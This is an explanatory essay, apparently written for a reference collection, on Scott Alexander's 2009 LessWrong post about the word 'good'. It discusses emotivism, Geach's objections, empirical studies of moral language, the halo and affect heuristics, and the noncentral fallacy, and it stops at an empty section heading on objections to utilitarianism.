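# "The Trouble With 'Good'": Scott Alexander's 2009 post on moral vocabulary

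## The post and its claim about what "good" means

"The Trouble With 'Good'" is an essay on moral vocabulary that Scott Alexander posted on 17 April 2009 to LessWrong, a group blog about human reasoning that was then in its first months. Alexander, who later wrote the blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten, signed his LessWrong posts "Yvain". Many of the site's readers had arrived through the Sequences, the essays on reasoning that Eliezer Yudkowsky had been publishing since 2006. Alexander wrote for people who knew those essays. The post has 137 comments, some of which raise objections that philosophers had been debating for fifty years.

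Alexander combines utilitarianism, a theory in normative ethics, with emotivism, a theory in metaethics. Normative ethics is the study of what people ought to do, and utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone equally. Metaethics is the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true. Emotivism, which A. J. Ayer made famous in 1936, holds that moral statements express approval or disapproval and do not state facts. It is nicknamed the yay/boo theory. On this view, someone who says that murdering kittens is wrong is booing kitten murderers, so the statement, like a boo, is neither true nor false. Emotivism belongs to a wider family, non-cognitivism, whose members all deny that moral judgments are beliefs about moral facts. More refined modern versions of emotivism are usually called expressivism.

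The post opens with Alexander describing himself as "a normative utilitarian and a descriptive emotivist". In his account, emotivism describes how people normally make moral judgments, and utilitarianism is the procedure they should switch to when a moral problem is hard. The two views are consistent, just as a psychologist can hold that people guess at probabilities from memorable examples and that they ought to calculate instead. But this leaves open what makes utilitarianism correct. If moral statements are only cheers and boos, then "utilitarianism is correct" would seem to be one more cheer. A commenter made roughly this point, saying that every moral theory, including utilitarianism, rests in the end on a "yay" for something.

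### The evidence from usage

Alexander supports the descriptive half of his claim with two observations. The first is that billions of people make moral statements every day without knowing what those statements reduce to, or feeling that they ought to reduce to anything. The second is that people use "good" and "bad" for very different subjects. He writes that an average person may think that pizza is good and seafood bad, that the book was good and the film bad, and likewise for Israel and Palestine, evolution and creationism, and dogs and cats. Some of these look like moral beliefs, some like factual beliefs and some like matters of taste, yet the speaker has no sense of switching between meanings. By contrast, people notice that "right" means "correct" in one sentence and "opposite of left" in another. Alexander concludes that emotivism captures the sameness of "good", because under that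 theory the speaker is saying "yay pizza", "yay dogs" and "boo creationism".

Alexander suggests that moral judgment may use the same mental machinery as choosing food and pets, since evolution reuses old parts. In his account, this machinery gives each thing a single overall score that adds up its good and bad.

All of this rests on introspection, and Alexander's first readers did not all report the same experience. Two replied that the various uses of "good" did feel different, and one of them attributed this to a habit of talking about ethics. Another reader, an ethicist, made no distinction between moral goodness and the goodness of a chair.

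Even if most people do feel the sameness Alexander describes, a commenter quoted the philosopher Peter Geach, whose *Good and Evil* (1956) explains it differently. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" does not split this way, because if it did, a big flea would be a big animal. Geach called adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "big" attributive, and argued that "good" is always attributive. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they can learn that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car this way. Geach held that when "good" seems to stand alone, the listener has to supply a noun such as "knife", "stomach" or "burglar", because nothing is just good.

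Geach then turned to an argument made by his contemporaries at Oxford. They reasoned that a good knife and a good stomach have different traits, so if "good" described things, it would have a different meaning for every noun. Since it clearly does not have thousands of meanings, its one constant meaning must be commendation. Alexander reasons in the same way, with the feeling of sameness as his premise. Geach called the argument "a mere fallacy" and compared "good" to "square of" in arithmetic. The square of 2 is double 2, and the square of 3 is triple 3. No single multiplier turns every number into its square, yet "square of" has one meaning, and squaring is still multiplying. On his account, "good" likewise follows a constant rule that yields a different description for each noun. A good pizza and a good dog need not share any traits for the word to mean the same thing in both phrases.

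So Geach's theory also fits the feeling, and for pizza, books and films it fits better than emotivism, because it covers cases in which the speaker is not expressing approval. A commando leader who calls someone a good cut-throat is describing a skill, and a person who does not care about cricket can still know what a good batting wicket is.

The political items on Alexander's list are harder for Geach to explain. He thought that a proper name carries a noun with it, so that "Israel is good" would have to mean something like "Israel is a good state". The partisans Alexander has in mind mean something vaguer, closer to "I am for Israel". Geach's critics make a similar point with the nuclear missile, which a person may call bad, even evil, while admitting that it is an excellent missile. Geach answered that it is illegitimate to try to use "good" or "bad" with no noun in view. But this grants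 that people try, and Alexander wanted a theory of what they are doing when they try. Still, both regard "are guns bad?" as an unfinished question. They disagree about how to finish it, since Geach thought it senseless to ask whether an event as such is good or bad, while utilitarians rank whole states of the world. Nieswandt (2018), in *Peter Geach's Ethics*, reads *Good and Evil* as a rejection both of expressivism and of the belief in a special, non-natural property of goodness.

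### Moral words inside arguments

A different commenter objected that nobody can use "yay" and "boo" in an argument, and that they cannot be reasons. Whether to eat an apple depends on more than how one feels about apples; the apple might be poisonous. Philosophers know the developed form of this objection as the Frege-Geach problem, after Geach and the logician Gottlob Frege, from whom Geach took the underlying idea. The usual example is a three-line argument:

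1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

An emotivist reads the first line as a boo for lying. The second line contains the same words, but a person who says it is not booing anything, and even someone who thinks lying is fine could accept it. If "lying is wrong" means a boo in the first line and something else in the second, the argument uses the phrase in two senses and proves nothing. Yet it is obviously a good argument. The handbook chapter *The Frege Geach Problem* gives a non-moral parallel. Suppose someone claims that "the cat is not on Matt" is simply an act of denial. A person who says "if the cat is not on Matt, then he won't get hives" is not denying anything. Without the denial, the condition becomes "the cat is on Matt", which is the wrong condition.

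The best-known expressivist reply is Simon Blackburn's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its *Supplement to Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*. Blackburn reads the "if" sentence as an attitude towards other attitudes, namely approval of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of the brother's lying. Someone who has that attitude and disapproves of lying, but does not mind sending the little brother to lie, has clashing feelings, which Blackburn calls "a fractured sensibility". That is a fault, but it is not obviously the same fault as accepting the premises of a valid argument and denying its conclusion. In *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, Mark Schroeder says the objection does not refute expressivists outright, because they may say that the meaning of a complex sentence depends on the attitudes its parts express.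 However, they still need to explain how this dependence works.

The Frege-Geach problem may not affect Alexander's claim. One reader in the thread thought the word "emotivism" was misleading people. On that reading, Alexander was making an empirical claim about what goes on in people's heads when they call something good, not offering a theory of what the sentence means. His own answer about the apple fits this. The mind notices the poison and marks the apple down heavily. When someone asks why the apple is bad, the mind then produces whatever reason seems most plausible, which will probably be the poison. The Frege-Geach problem concerns which arguments are valid, and an account of what causes a moral judgment can be true however that problem is solved.

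However, this defence doesn't cover a remark in which Alexander praises emotivism as an account of "what people actually mean" by their moral claims. That is a claim about meaning, so he has to give it up or defend it against Geach. The psychological version isn't entirely free of the difficulty either. Alexander's own example of bad reasoning about drug policy is that if drugs are bad, getting rid of them would be good. People who think this way use "bad" inside an "if" clause, and a psychology made only of yays and boos needs something more to explain how they do it.

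### What ordinary speakers take themselves to be doing

Researchers have studied what ordinary speakers mean by moral statements. In 2008 the psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley gave people moral statements and asked whether each was true, false, or "an opinion or attitude". The third answer drew 62%. In a second experiment, 47% said there could be no correct answer about whether the statement was true. Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, distrust these figures, which seem to support emotivism. "Opinion" can mean a belief one is slightly unsure of. Many people also hear "true" as "objectively true", so someone who thinks morality consists of facts about their own culture might avoid the word.

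Pölzler and Wright therefore taught their participants the distinction before asking about it. They recruited 172 people, partly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and partly at the College of Charleston, and kept the 117 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Participants learned that some sentences make claims about how things are, including claims about what a person or a culture thinks, while others only express feelings or intentions. They practised on examples such as "Garlic lowers cholesterol" and "Yikes!". Asked about moral sentences in general, 73% said that such sentences make claims that are true or false. Participants also classified ten moral statements, on subjects from abortion to adultery, and 76% of their answers classified the statement as making such a claim. Among the 62 participants who best understood the task, the figures were slightly higher, at 79% and 78%.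 The lowest figure for any statement was 62%, for a version of the golden rule, which was the only one of the ten to use the word "good".

A non-cognitivist can answer that people call a moral sentence "true" merely to agree with it, as one might say "so true" after a boo. But Pölzler and Wright had asked people to explain their answers, and of the 86 who chose "true or false" in the general question, only one wrote anything suggesting this, while 54 wrote about facts, beliefs or how things are. This is strong evidence against the idea that people on reflection mean "boo" when they say "wrong". It is much weaker evidence against a claim about what causes moral judgments, since people may not be able to observe those causes in themselves. Alexander argued in the comments that what people believe about their own reasons is mostly educated guesswork. Pölzler and Wright also considered six compromise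 theories and found that one fit their data reasonably well. It holds that moral sentences state facts, while the thinking behind them consists of attitudes. Alexander's view comes close to this once he drops the claim about meaning.

There is also evidence from the other direction. If "murder is wrong" expresses disapproval the way "it is raining" expresses belief, then "murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" should sound as odd as "it is raining but I don't believe it is raining". Philosophers call the second kind of sentence Moore's paradox. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, asked English speakers whether such sentences made sense. Half the sentences used "I" and half used a name such as Ann or Bill. They also varied the act between murder, volunteering, eating meat and an unspecified "what she did", so that opinions about murder would not drive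 the answers.

In Soria-Ruiz and Franzén's first main study, the 48 participants left after exclusions found "but I don't disapprove of it" clearly worse than "but Bill doesn't disapprove of it". The gap was smaller than for Moore's paradox, and participants accepted the "I" version about as often as they rejected it. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén suspected that some participants were taking "wrong" to mean wrong by society's standards. In a later study with 54 participants, they added "that's my opinion" after the moral claim, and acceptance of the "I" version fell well below half.

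So calling something wrong does suggest that the speaker disapproves of it, though apparently less strongly than asserting something suggests that the speaker believes it. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the researchers excluded everyone who didn't find Moore's paradox odd, and that rule by itself produces a large gap on the Moorean side. They tested only "wrong", not "good". A philosopher who thinks that moral statements report facts can also accept the finding, since people who believe an act is wrong usually disapprove of it.

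### Two other answers from LessWrong

Alexander's readers already had a rival account from Yudkowsky, who had written a series of essays on metaethics the summer before. In *Inseparably Right; or, Joy in the Merely Good* (2008), Yudkowsky describes the mind much as Alexander later would. The brain weighs many considerations, such as life, happiness, truth and freedom, then attaches an internal label that people recognise as "good". Yudkowsky argues that "good" refers to those considerations themselves, together with whatever changes a person would make to them after hearing every relevant argument, even though the label feels like a separate property. On this view, "good" is a fixed standard that a person's approval at a given moment can fail to match.

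In the comments he gave a test for telling a value from a mere preference, which is to ask whether the right choice would change if the person's feelings changed. Someone picks rocky road ice cream because they like walnuts better than almonds. If they came to prefer almonds, almond praline would be the right choice, so the choice rests on a preference. But if someone who would pull a child off the train tracks stopped caring about children, almost everybody would say that leaving the child there would not be right. The test puts Alexander's pizza example on one side and his murdered kittens on the other, which suggests that a single question can reveal a difference hidden by the word "good". An emotivist can still reply that the judgment about the child may be one more boo, aimed at a future self who has stopped caring.

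Yudkowsky's view has more trouble explaining disagreement. A commenter argued that if Bob says abortion is wrong, Sally says it is not, and each is referring to a personal standard, then both statements may be true and the two are not disagreeing. Another commenter replied that humans share an evolved psychology, so their standards are nearly the same and they differ mainly in which arguments they have heard. That is a large empirical assumption, and emotivists don't need it, because on their view Bob and Sally have opposed attitudes and each wants the other to change.

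In *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*, Luke Muehlhauser (2011) argues that moral words mean different things to different speakers. He compares them to "sound" in the puzzle about a tree that falls where nobody can hear it. Whether the tree makes a sound depends on whether the word means vibrations in the air or an experience in a brain, and once the speaker has chosen a meaning, the puzzle is solved. Similarly, some people who say "stealing is wrong" are saying "yuck", some are giving an order, and some are asserting a fact, perhaps about God's will or about the balance of pain and pleasure. Muehlhauser recommends finding out which meaning the speaker has in mind and then answering that question. On this view, emotivism is true of some speakers and false of others. Pölzler and Wright's survey offers some support for this, since 35% of participants treated every moral sentence as true or false,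 7% treated none of them that way, and the rest gave mixed answers.

Muehlhauser admits that asking people what they mean has limits. He suspects that the definition people give on request never quite matches the notion they actually use, which they cannot inspect. One reader objected that people often change each other's minds about moral questions without defining anything. Muehlhauser conceded that many speakers have little idea what they mean by "ought", and that emotivism may roughly describe what those speakers are doing. Alexander was writing about these speakers, who make moral statements every day and never wonder what the statements reduce to. Pölzler and Wright's participants no longer fit that description, because they had been given a lesson and two quizzes on the subject.

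## A single good-or-bad score and the errors it causes

Alexander compares the mind to LessWrong's karma system to explain how such speakers reach their judgments. Readers of the site vote each post or comment up or down, and the site displays the total. In Alexander's "outrageous metaphor", the mind keeps a similar total for every concept. Someone allergic to cats takes a couple of points off "cats". News of a terrorist attack by a Palestinian takes a few points off "Palestinians", and a witty remark by the biologist Richard Dawkins adds some to "atheism". People then seek, use or endorse things with high totals, and avoid, discard or condemn things with low ones.

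People often remember the totals after forgetting the reasons for them. One reader asked whether this was Alexander's point, since "good" might just be shorthand for reasons the speaker could still list. Another thought so, and added that people may recall their reasons if they try, but will probably include a few false ones and forget the reasons on the other side. A third described refusing to invite someone who was "bad news", with no memory of why. A fourth had seen *Moulin Rouge* on a very enjoyable date and still half-believed it was a favourite film, despite never wanting to watch it again. Forgetting the reasons is not always a fault, though, since someone who has worked through the proof of a theorem can sensibly forget the proof and keep using the theorem.

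In a footnote, Alexander limits the model to how the mind combines and uses judgments, not where they first come from. He guesses that a thing gets its first score by association with things that already have one, and that these associations start from built-in reactions to things like pain, hunger and death, with some input from reasoning. The karma comparison can therefore explain how a terrorist attack changes the score of "Palestinians", but not why anyone minds the attack.

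### Evidence for a good-bad scale

Research on rating scales gives the idea some support. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed a method in which people rate concepts, such as "moon" or "peace", on scales between opposite adjectives, such as warm and cold or fair and unfair. Ratings on different scales tend to move together, and three dimensions account for much of the variation: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Researchers have found the same three dimensions in about 30 language communities. According to Wikipedia's article *Semantic differential*, evaluation accounted for most of the variance.

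A commenter on Alexander's post remembered a similar analysis of English words, in which good-bad accounted for 65% of the variance in a space of only ten dimensions and calm-exciting for another 20%. Alexander asked how anyone could fit English into ten dimensions without first reducing it to a few broad variables. Osgood's result also depends on the choice of scales. "Fair" and "beautiful" are already praise, so a list with many such pairs will produce a large evaluative dimension. These studies concern the associations words carry, so people could react to most words as good or bad without basing their decisions on a single score.

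Another commenter, citing research on "affective asynchrony", said that people rate goodness and badness separately, like upvotes and downvotes, and that only the combined result is visible from outside. Fifty upvotes and fifty downvotes give the same total as no votes, but a person torn about a job offer is in a different state from one who doesn't care about it. If the commenter is right, the mind has more information than Alexander's single score contains, and loses it only when it has to act or to answer "good or bad?".

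### Irrelevant votes and how they spread

Alexander first complains that votes in the karma system can come from events with little bearing on a thing's merits. Shortly before the 2008 US presidential election, Ashley Todd, a campaigner for the Republican John McCain, said that a supporter of Barack Obama had cut a "B" into her face. Alexander's Republican friends emailed him to say that this proved them right, while his Democratic friends grumbled that someone had probably made it up. When it turned out that Todd had invented the attack, the two sides swapped roles. Both had accepted that one supporter's behaviour counts for or against a candidate.

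Alexander returned to the case in *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014), where he quotes John Moody, an executive at Fox News. Moody wrote that the attack could be a "watershed event", and that if it was a hoax, McCain's bid for the presidency was over. Emails and forecasts like these are imperfect evidence of how people think, because someone may spread a story to sway others even if it hasn't changed their own view. But the tactic only works if other voters react the way Alexander describes.

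Alexander wrote in 2009 that to a Bayesian, an attack by an Obama supporter would be "balderdash" as evidence against Obama. Commenters corrected him. A Bayesian revises the probability of a belief according to how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false, so the attack would count against Obama, but only by a tiny amount.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a voter thinks Obama and McCain equally likely to be the worse president, and that such an attack is 1.01 times as likely if Obama would be the worse one. The attack moves the odds that Obama would be worse from 1:1 to 1.01:1, which raises the probability from 50% to about 50.25%. The ratio must be close to 1 because a huge movement will contain some violent people whatever its candidate is like. In the 2014 essay, Alexander estimates that about 1% of the population are psychopaths, so a movement of a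 million people would include about 10,000 of them.

Small pieces of evidence can still add up. One commenter observed that a single violent Hitler supporter is not much evidence against Hitler, while thousands of apparently sane people committing horrors are damning. A hundred independent incidents like the one above would multiply the odds by 1.01 a hundred times, or by about 2.7, and raise the probability to 73%. A Bayesian can do this by addition, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. Keeping a running total is therefore not irrational in itself, and the mistake in the Todd case was the size of the vote.

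In 2009 Alexander did not explain how a stranger with a knife could lower a presidential candidate's score. His 2014 essay proposes a mechanism in which concepts are nodes in a network and the links between them carry scores from one to another. "Israel" and "Palestine" have a strong negative link, so whatever raises one lowers the other. The linguist Noam Chomsky, who supports the Palestinian cause, has a weak positive link to "Palestine" and a weak negative one to "Israel". Someone who likes both Israel and Chomsky will therefore come to like Palestine a little more or Chomsky a little less.

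Alexander then adds Cuba, socialism and Che Guevara to the model. He notices that it predicts, strangely, that people who like Che are more likely to oppose Israel's bombing of Gaza. He counts this in the model's favour because the prediction seems to be true. He expects a large enough network to settle into something like the division between left and right.

He admits in the essay that he knows nothing about neural networks. Psychologists have, however, built models much like his. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, describe a network whose nodes stand for beliefs, pieces of evidence and feelings. Activation spreads in both directions along positive and negative links until the whole network fits together as well as it can. If each node *i* has a value *x*ᵢ, and the link between nodes *i* and *j* has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ, the measure of fit is:

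coherence = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ

The sum is halved because it counts each pair twice. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights in Alexander's example are −1 between Israel and Palestine, +0.2 between Chomsky and Palestine, and −0.2 between Chomsky and Israel. Someone who likes Israel and Chomsky (+1 each) and dislikes Palestine (−1) has a coherence of 1 − 0.2 − 0.2, or 0.6. Turning against Chomsky raises it to 1.4. Switching sides on Israel and Palestine while still liking Chomsky also gives 1.4, but it requires changing two attitudes, which are probably stronger. In Simon and Read's account, weakly held attitudes change more easily.

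Experiments have found that people's judgment of one question can influence their judgment of unrelated ones. In one experiment that Simon and Read describe, participants judged a libel suit brought by a company against a shareholder, Jack Smith, who had posted negative rumours about it. Some participants learned that Smith was a conscientious investor, and others that he ruined companies to buy them cheaply. The second group thought worse of his motives and found against him more often. They also judged the other disputed points differently, including the meaning of the company's bylaws and the importance of free speech on the internet, though these had little or nothing to do with Smith's past.

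Related experiments support the idea that people forget the other side. By the end of a task, participants could not accurately recall the ratings they had given at the start, even when offered money to do so. The ratings they remembered were closer to their new views.

This is good evidence that judgments spread along irrelevant links, but weaker evidence that they spread as a good-or-bad score. Activation in Simon and Read's network can represent how firmly a person believes something, without representing approval. One of their examples is a smudged three-letter word. The first letter could be B or D, the second E or F, and the third B or D. Readers see "bed" because it is the only English word among the possibilities, and then see each letter as the one that "bed" requires. The same process could connect Smith's past to the bylaws without a good-or-bad score. Like Alexander, Simon and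 Read leave open where the initial judgments come from. They also regard the process as mostly useful, and attribute its errors to links and nodes that should not affect the conclusion.

### A score that feeds on itself

Existing votes can also influence new ones. LessWrong readers called this an information cascade, and Yudkowsky calls the version inside one person's head an "affective death spiral". An admirer counts an ambiguous fact about a hero in his or her favour, which raises the score, and then interprets the next ambiguous fact even more favourably. If each ambiguous fact added a vote worth a tenth of the current score, a score of 10 would rise to about 26 after ten facts, and a score of −10 would fall to about −26.

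Votes on the site did not always work this way. One reader said that people sometimes upvoted a comment only because its score had fallen below zero, and another avoided upvoting things that already had enough votes. Such voters stop a spiral by moving a score back towards what they think it should be. But they need an opinion of their own to compare with the total, so someone who remembers only the total and none of the reasons behind it can't correct it.

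A 1979 experiment by Charles Lord and colleagues, which Simon and Read discuss at length, looks more like a spiral. The participants held strong views for or against the death penalty. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter crime and one finding that they do not, and the researchers varied which method went with which result. Participants judged the study that agreed with them convincing and well done, and found fault with the other. They reported that their views became more extreme after reading this mixed evidence.

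### One score for every trait

People also tend to give every part of a thing the same score. When Alexander wrote the post, Yudkowsky had 2,486 karma on LessWrong. Alexander writes that a reader asked how good Yudkowsky was at philosophy would guess somewhere around the level it takes to get 2,486 karma, and would say the same about his economics and his prose. Alexander could judge these abilities separately after reading the posts, but he expected the number to influence his estimates anyway.

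Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Alexander's readers knew it from Yudkowsky's essay *The Halo Effect*, which quotes the psychologist Robert Cialdini on physical attractiveness. In Canada's 1974 federal elections, good-looking candidates received over 2.5 times as many votes as unattractive ones, yet 73% of the voters surveyed flatly denied that looks had influenced them. These figures come from an unpublished thesis, and attractive candidates may have had other advantages, such as money. In a staged trial, where such advantages don't interfere, mock jurors awarded an average of $5,623 in damages when the defendant was better looking than the victim and $10,051 when the victim was better looking.

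The affect heuristic is the same habit applied to things as well as people. Someone who has to answer a specific question about a thing consults a general good or bad feeling about it. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) uses this to explain why people who rate a technology as risky usually rate it as less beneficial. They do so even though risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together across real technologies, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

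In the first of two experiments, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, on the theory that people in a hurry rely more on feelings. For the average item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks it was −0.71 and 0.07. The samples were small, and the difference between the groups was borderline when the researchers compared correlations within each student's own ratings.

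The second experiment tested cause and effect. In Oregon, 219 students rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. After students read that nuclear power was safe, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. Their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text had not mentioned benefits. Across the 12 combinations of text and technology, the correlation between the change in risk rating and the change in benefit rating was −0.75.

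This correlation makes the effect look more consistent than it was, because averaging hides differences between students. The text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in only half of all cases. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved the opposite way 23% of the time.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The correlations were −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. On average, reading about high risks lowered benefit ratings by 1.01 points out of ten, reading about low risks raised them by 0.74, and reading about high benefits lowered risk ratings by 0.62.

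The fourth result did not fit a single score, which predicts that people who read that a technology has few benefits will rate its risks higher. They did rate its benefits lower, but their risk ratings fell by 0.14 points. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not stir much feeling, or that people know useless technologies are seldom dangerous. They also stress that neither their study nor the original showed that feelings cause the link between the two ratings. Finucane and colleagues had considered an explanation for earlier results that does not rely on feelings, which is that people asked about benefits work out the benefits minus the risks.

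Steven Byrnes, whose theory of the brain gives a central role to a good-or-bad signal, offers another explanation in *Valence & Beliefs*. People talk so often about whether things are good or bad that they mistake other questions for this one. When asked how beneficial food preservatives are to society, some respondents may have answered whether preservatives are good overall. In that case, Byrnes writes, the affect heuristic is partly "a miscommunication". Respondents could have separate beliefs about risks and benefits but not report them. This would weaken the evidence that the overall score distorts beliefs. It would not weaken Alexander's broader claim, since replacing a question about benefits with one about goodness is what he says people do.

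Byrnes also argues that a halo is often accurate. Talented people tend to be more conscientious than average, murderers tend to be dishonest, and a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres. This is partly because people attach bad feelings to whatever accompanies bad things. If murderers tended to wear purple shirts, people would start to dislike purple shirts, and would then be right to expect one disliked trait to go with another. So a general impression is evidence about a specific trait, just as Todd's story, if true, would have been evidence about Obama. The error is giving it too much weight, and experiments that show only that an impression influences a judgment don't establish whether the influence is too large.

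### What the total leaves out

Alexander calls the last fault "the world-breaking problem", and it would remain even if every vote were relevant and had the right weight. Adding everything good and bad about a thing into one total destroys the information about what the votes were for. Alexander has a gut feeling that guns are bad, because they are loud, scary and dangerous. That feeling can lead someone to conclude that there should be fewer guns, and therefore gun control. Alexander doesn't claim that gun control is wrong, but the total for "guns" doesn't show what a particular law would do. He explains the popularity of the war on drugs in the same way.

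Alexander notes in the 2014 essay that most Americans opposed Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, but supported each of its parts when pollsters described them without the name. If so, people were scoring the name and ignoring the contents. But commenters objected that the list of parts left out the unpopular ones, above all the requirement to buy insurance. Someone who likes three provisions and hates a fourth can reasonably oppose the whole law.

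The choice of category causes further errors. "Drugs" covers cocaine, heroin, LSD and marijuana. Alexander compares LSD and marijuana to an innocent John Smith in a category with Hitler and Stalin, where the average will be terrible however nice he is. A commenter had seen a job advertisement in which the cigarette maker Philip Morris called itself a "drug-free workplace", though it presumably had plenty of nicotine and caffeine on the premises.

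People can learn to judge traits separately, without combining them into a single score. One reader recalled suddenly realising that nobody has to go into a "good" box or a "bad" box, since everyone has traits that belong in each. After that, the reader was no longer confused when an annoying person did something admirable.

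## Comparing actions instead of judging things

Someone who judges each trait separately still has to decide what to do. Alexander suggests asking which available action would have the best results, instead of whether a thing is good or bad. He takes this approach from utilitarianism, which ranks states, actions and decisions against one another but can't rank a noun on its own. He therefore calls "are drugs good or bad?" a category error. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with several people on it to a track with one. That problem has a utilitarian answer because there are two options to compare.

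One commenter replied that a person can assign one value to a world with drugs and another to a world without them. That is true, and many people would prefer the world without drugs. But a government can only choose between laws, and each law leaves some drugs in circulation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that drugs do 100 units of harm a year in a country that permits them. A ban deters some users and lowers that harm to 90, but prison sentences, policing and gang violence add 30. The total with the ban is 120, so the country is better off without the ban, even though everyone there agrees that drugs are bad.

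Making the drugs worse does not necessarily change the answer. If they did twice as much harm and the ban still prevented a tenth of it, the totals would be 200 without the ban and 210 with it. A ban that prevents a tenth of the harm is worth having only if drugs do more than 300 units of harm. If a more effective ban cut the original harm from 100 to 60, the total would be 90, which is better than having no ban. It might still be worse than a treatment programme that added 10 to the total and cut the harm from drugs to 70. The choice depends on how bad drugs are, together with how much harm each policy prevents and how much it adds to the total.

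### Slavery, taxation and the noncentral fallacy

Alexander is wary of "X is bad" even where nobody disagrees. A utilitarian would endorse "slavery is bad" over its opposite, but Alexander thinks they would first need to translate it into something like "in this situation, freeing the slaves has better results than not freeing them", perhaps adding that the same holds in broadly similar situations.

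Alexander illustrates the problem with an argument he attributes to anarchists. They argue that someone who pays X% of their income in tax works X% of the year for nothing, and has no choice about it. Slavery is forced work without pay, so taxation is slavery. Slavery is bad, so taxation is bad, and governments are no better than slave owners. Alexander says there are good arguments against taxation, but this isn't one of them.

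A commenter answered that taxpayers choose how much to work and slaves don't. Others brought up military conscription and compulsory community service, and one doubted that a slave who could choose how hard to work would stop being a slave. The first commenter then suggested dropping the subject before it became a quarrel about definitions. By then nobody was discussing what any tax pays for or what would happen without it.

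In 2012 Alexander named this pattern the noncentral fallacy and called it the worst argument in the world. Someone commits it by putting a thing in a category whose typical members provoke a strong emotion, then applying that emotion to the thing even though it is not a typical member. In his example, someone opposes a proposed statue of Martin Luther King because King was a criminal. King did knowingly break a law against peaceful protest. But people dislike criminals because the typical criminal is greedy, preys on the innocent and weakens society, and none of this was true of King.

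Alexander thinks this argument works very well in practice, though it looks silly when spelled out. The natural response is to protest that King was no criminal, but that moves the debate from the statue to the definition of "criminal", where King's defender will lose. The better response is that King was "the good kind of criminal", which is hard to say in front of an audience with no time to explain. In his 2014 essay, *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments*, Alexander illustrates the logical mistake more bluntly by saying that he and the Pope are both human, but he is not the Pope.

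People can make something seem good in the same way, by putting it in a category that others already approve of. One reader gave the example "abortion is a medical procedure", which is true but leaves out everything the two sides disagree about.

### A defence of arguing by category

Matthew Barnett, in *Defending the non-central fallacy*, objects that hardly anyone argues as crudely as Alexander's definition suggests. On Barnett's reading, people who say taxation is theft mean that the two are more alike than the listener has noticed, and that nobody should accept an excuse from a tax collector that they would refuse from a thief. Barnett quotes the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer, who defines theft as taking people's property without their consent, whatever the taker later does with the money.

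Barnett also imagines a tribe that throws people into lava after every solar eclipse. When anthropologists call this barbaric ritual sacrifice, the chief accuses them of the noncentral fallacy. He explains that bad ritual sacrifice is when other tribes sacrifice people to false gods, whereas his tribe's gods are real. So "ours is a special case" can be a bad excuse, and people are quickest to use it for customs they grew up with. The anthropologists can make their case without calling the practice ritual sacrifice, by pointing out that people are dying for nothing.

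A commenter on Barnett's post proposed sorting good uses from bad ones by naming the trait that makes typical members of the category bad and checking whether the disputed case has it. "King was a criminal" fails this test. "Eating meat is cruelty" passes, because farm animals do suffer, and the two sides can then discuss how much that suffering matters. Taxation falls in between. Alexander grants that it shares one fault with burglary, since the state takes the money whether or not the owner agrees. But burglary also does society no good, whereas a tax may pay for things worth more than the money would have been to its owners.

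Some of Barnett's readers rejected even the claim of a shared fault. One argued that citizens have something like a contract with the state, and that immigrants accept its terms explicitly. Barnett replied, again following Huemer, that no state offers a reasonable way to opt out. He said that using public roads does not show consent, because people who avoid the roads pay for them anyway, and that a kidnapped person who accepts a meal has not agreed to the kidnapping.

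Even if Barnett is right about consent, the policy question remains open. Huemer says that abolishing all taxation does not necessarily follow from calling it theft. Econlib's *Moral Parity and the Welfare State* quotes his comparison with Jean Valjean, who steals a loaf to feed his sister's starving children. Valjean's act is still theft, though it may be justified. Huemer finds it understandable that someone might think the same of taxation. If taxation is theft, its defenders have to justify it, and to do that they will have to mention what the taxes achieve.

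Alexander had already agreed in 2012 that it was fair to ask why someone condemns theft but accepts taxation when the two have features in common. But he saw no point in repeating "but it's theft!" once the other person had given reasons. As another of Barnett's readers explained, whatever makes the resemblance relevant is itself an argument and doesn't need the label. The label can also suggest things that don't apply. *The non-central fallacy and law* points out that "theft" and "murder" are legal categories with their own connotations, and a lawful tax doesn't break the law. Barnett's preferred argument for government, that people are better off with it than without it, is the kind of comparison Alexander recommends.

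### Objections to utilitarianism

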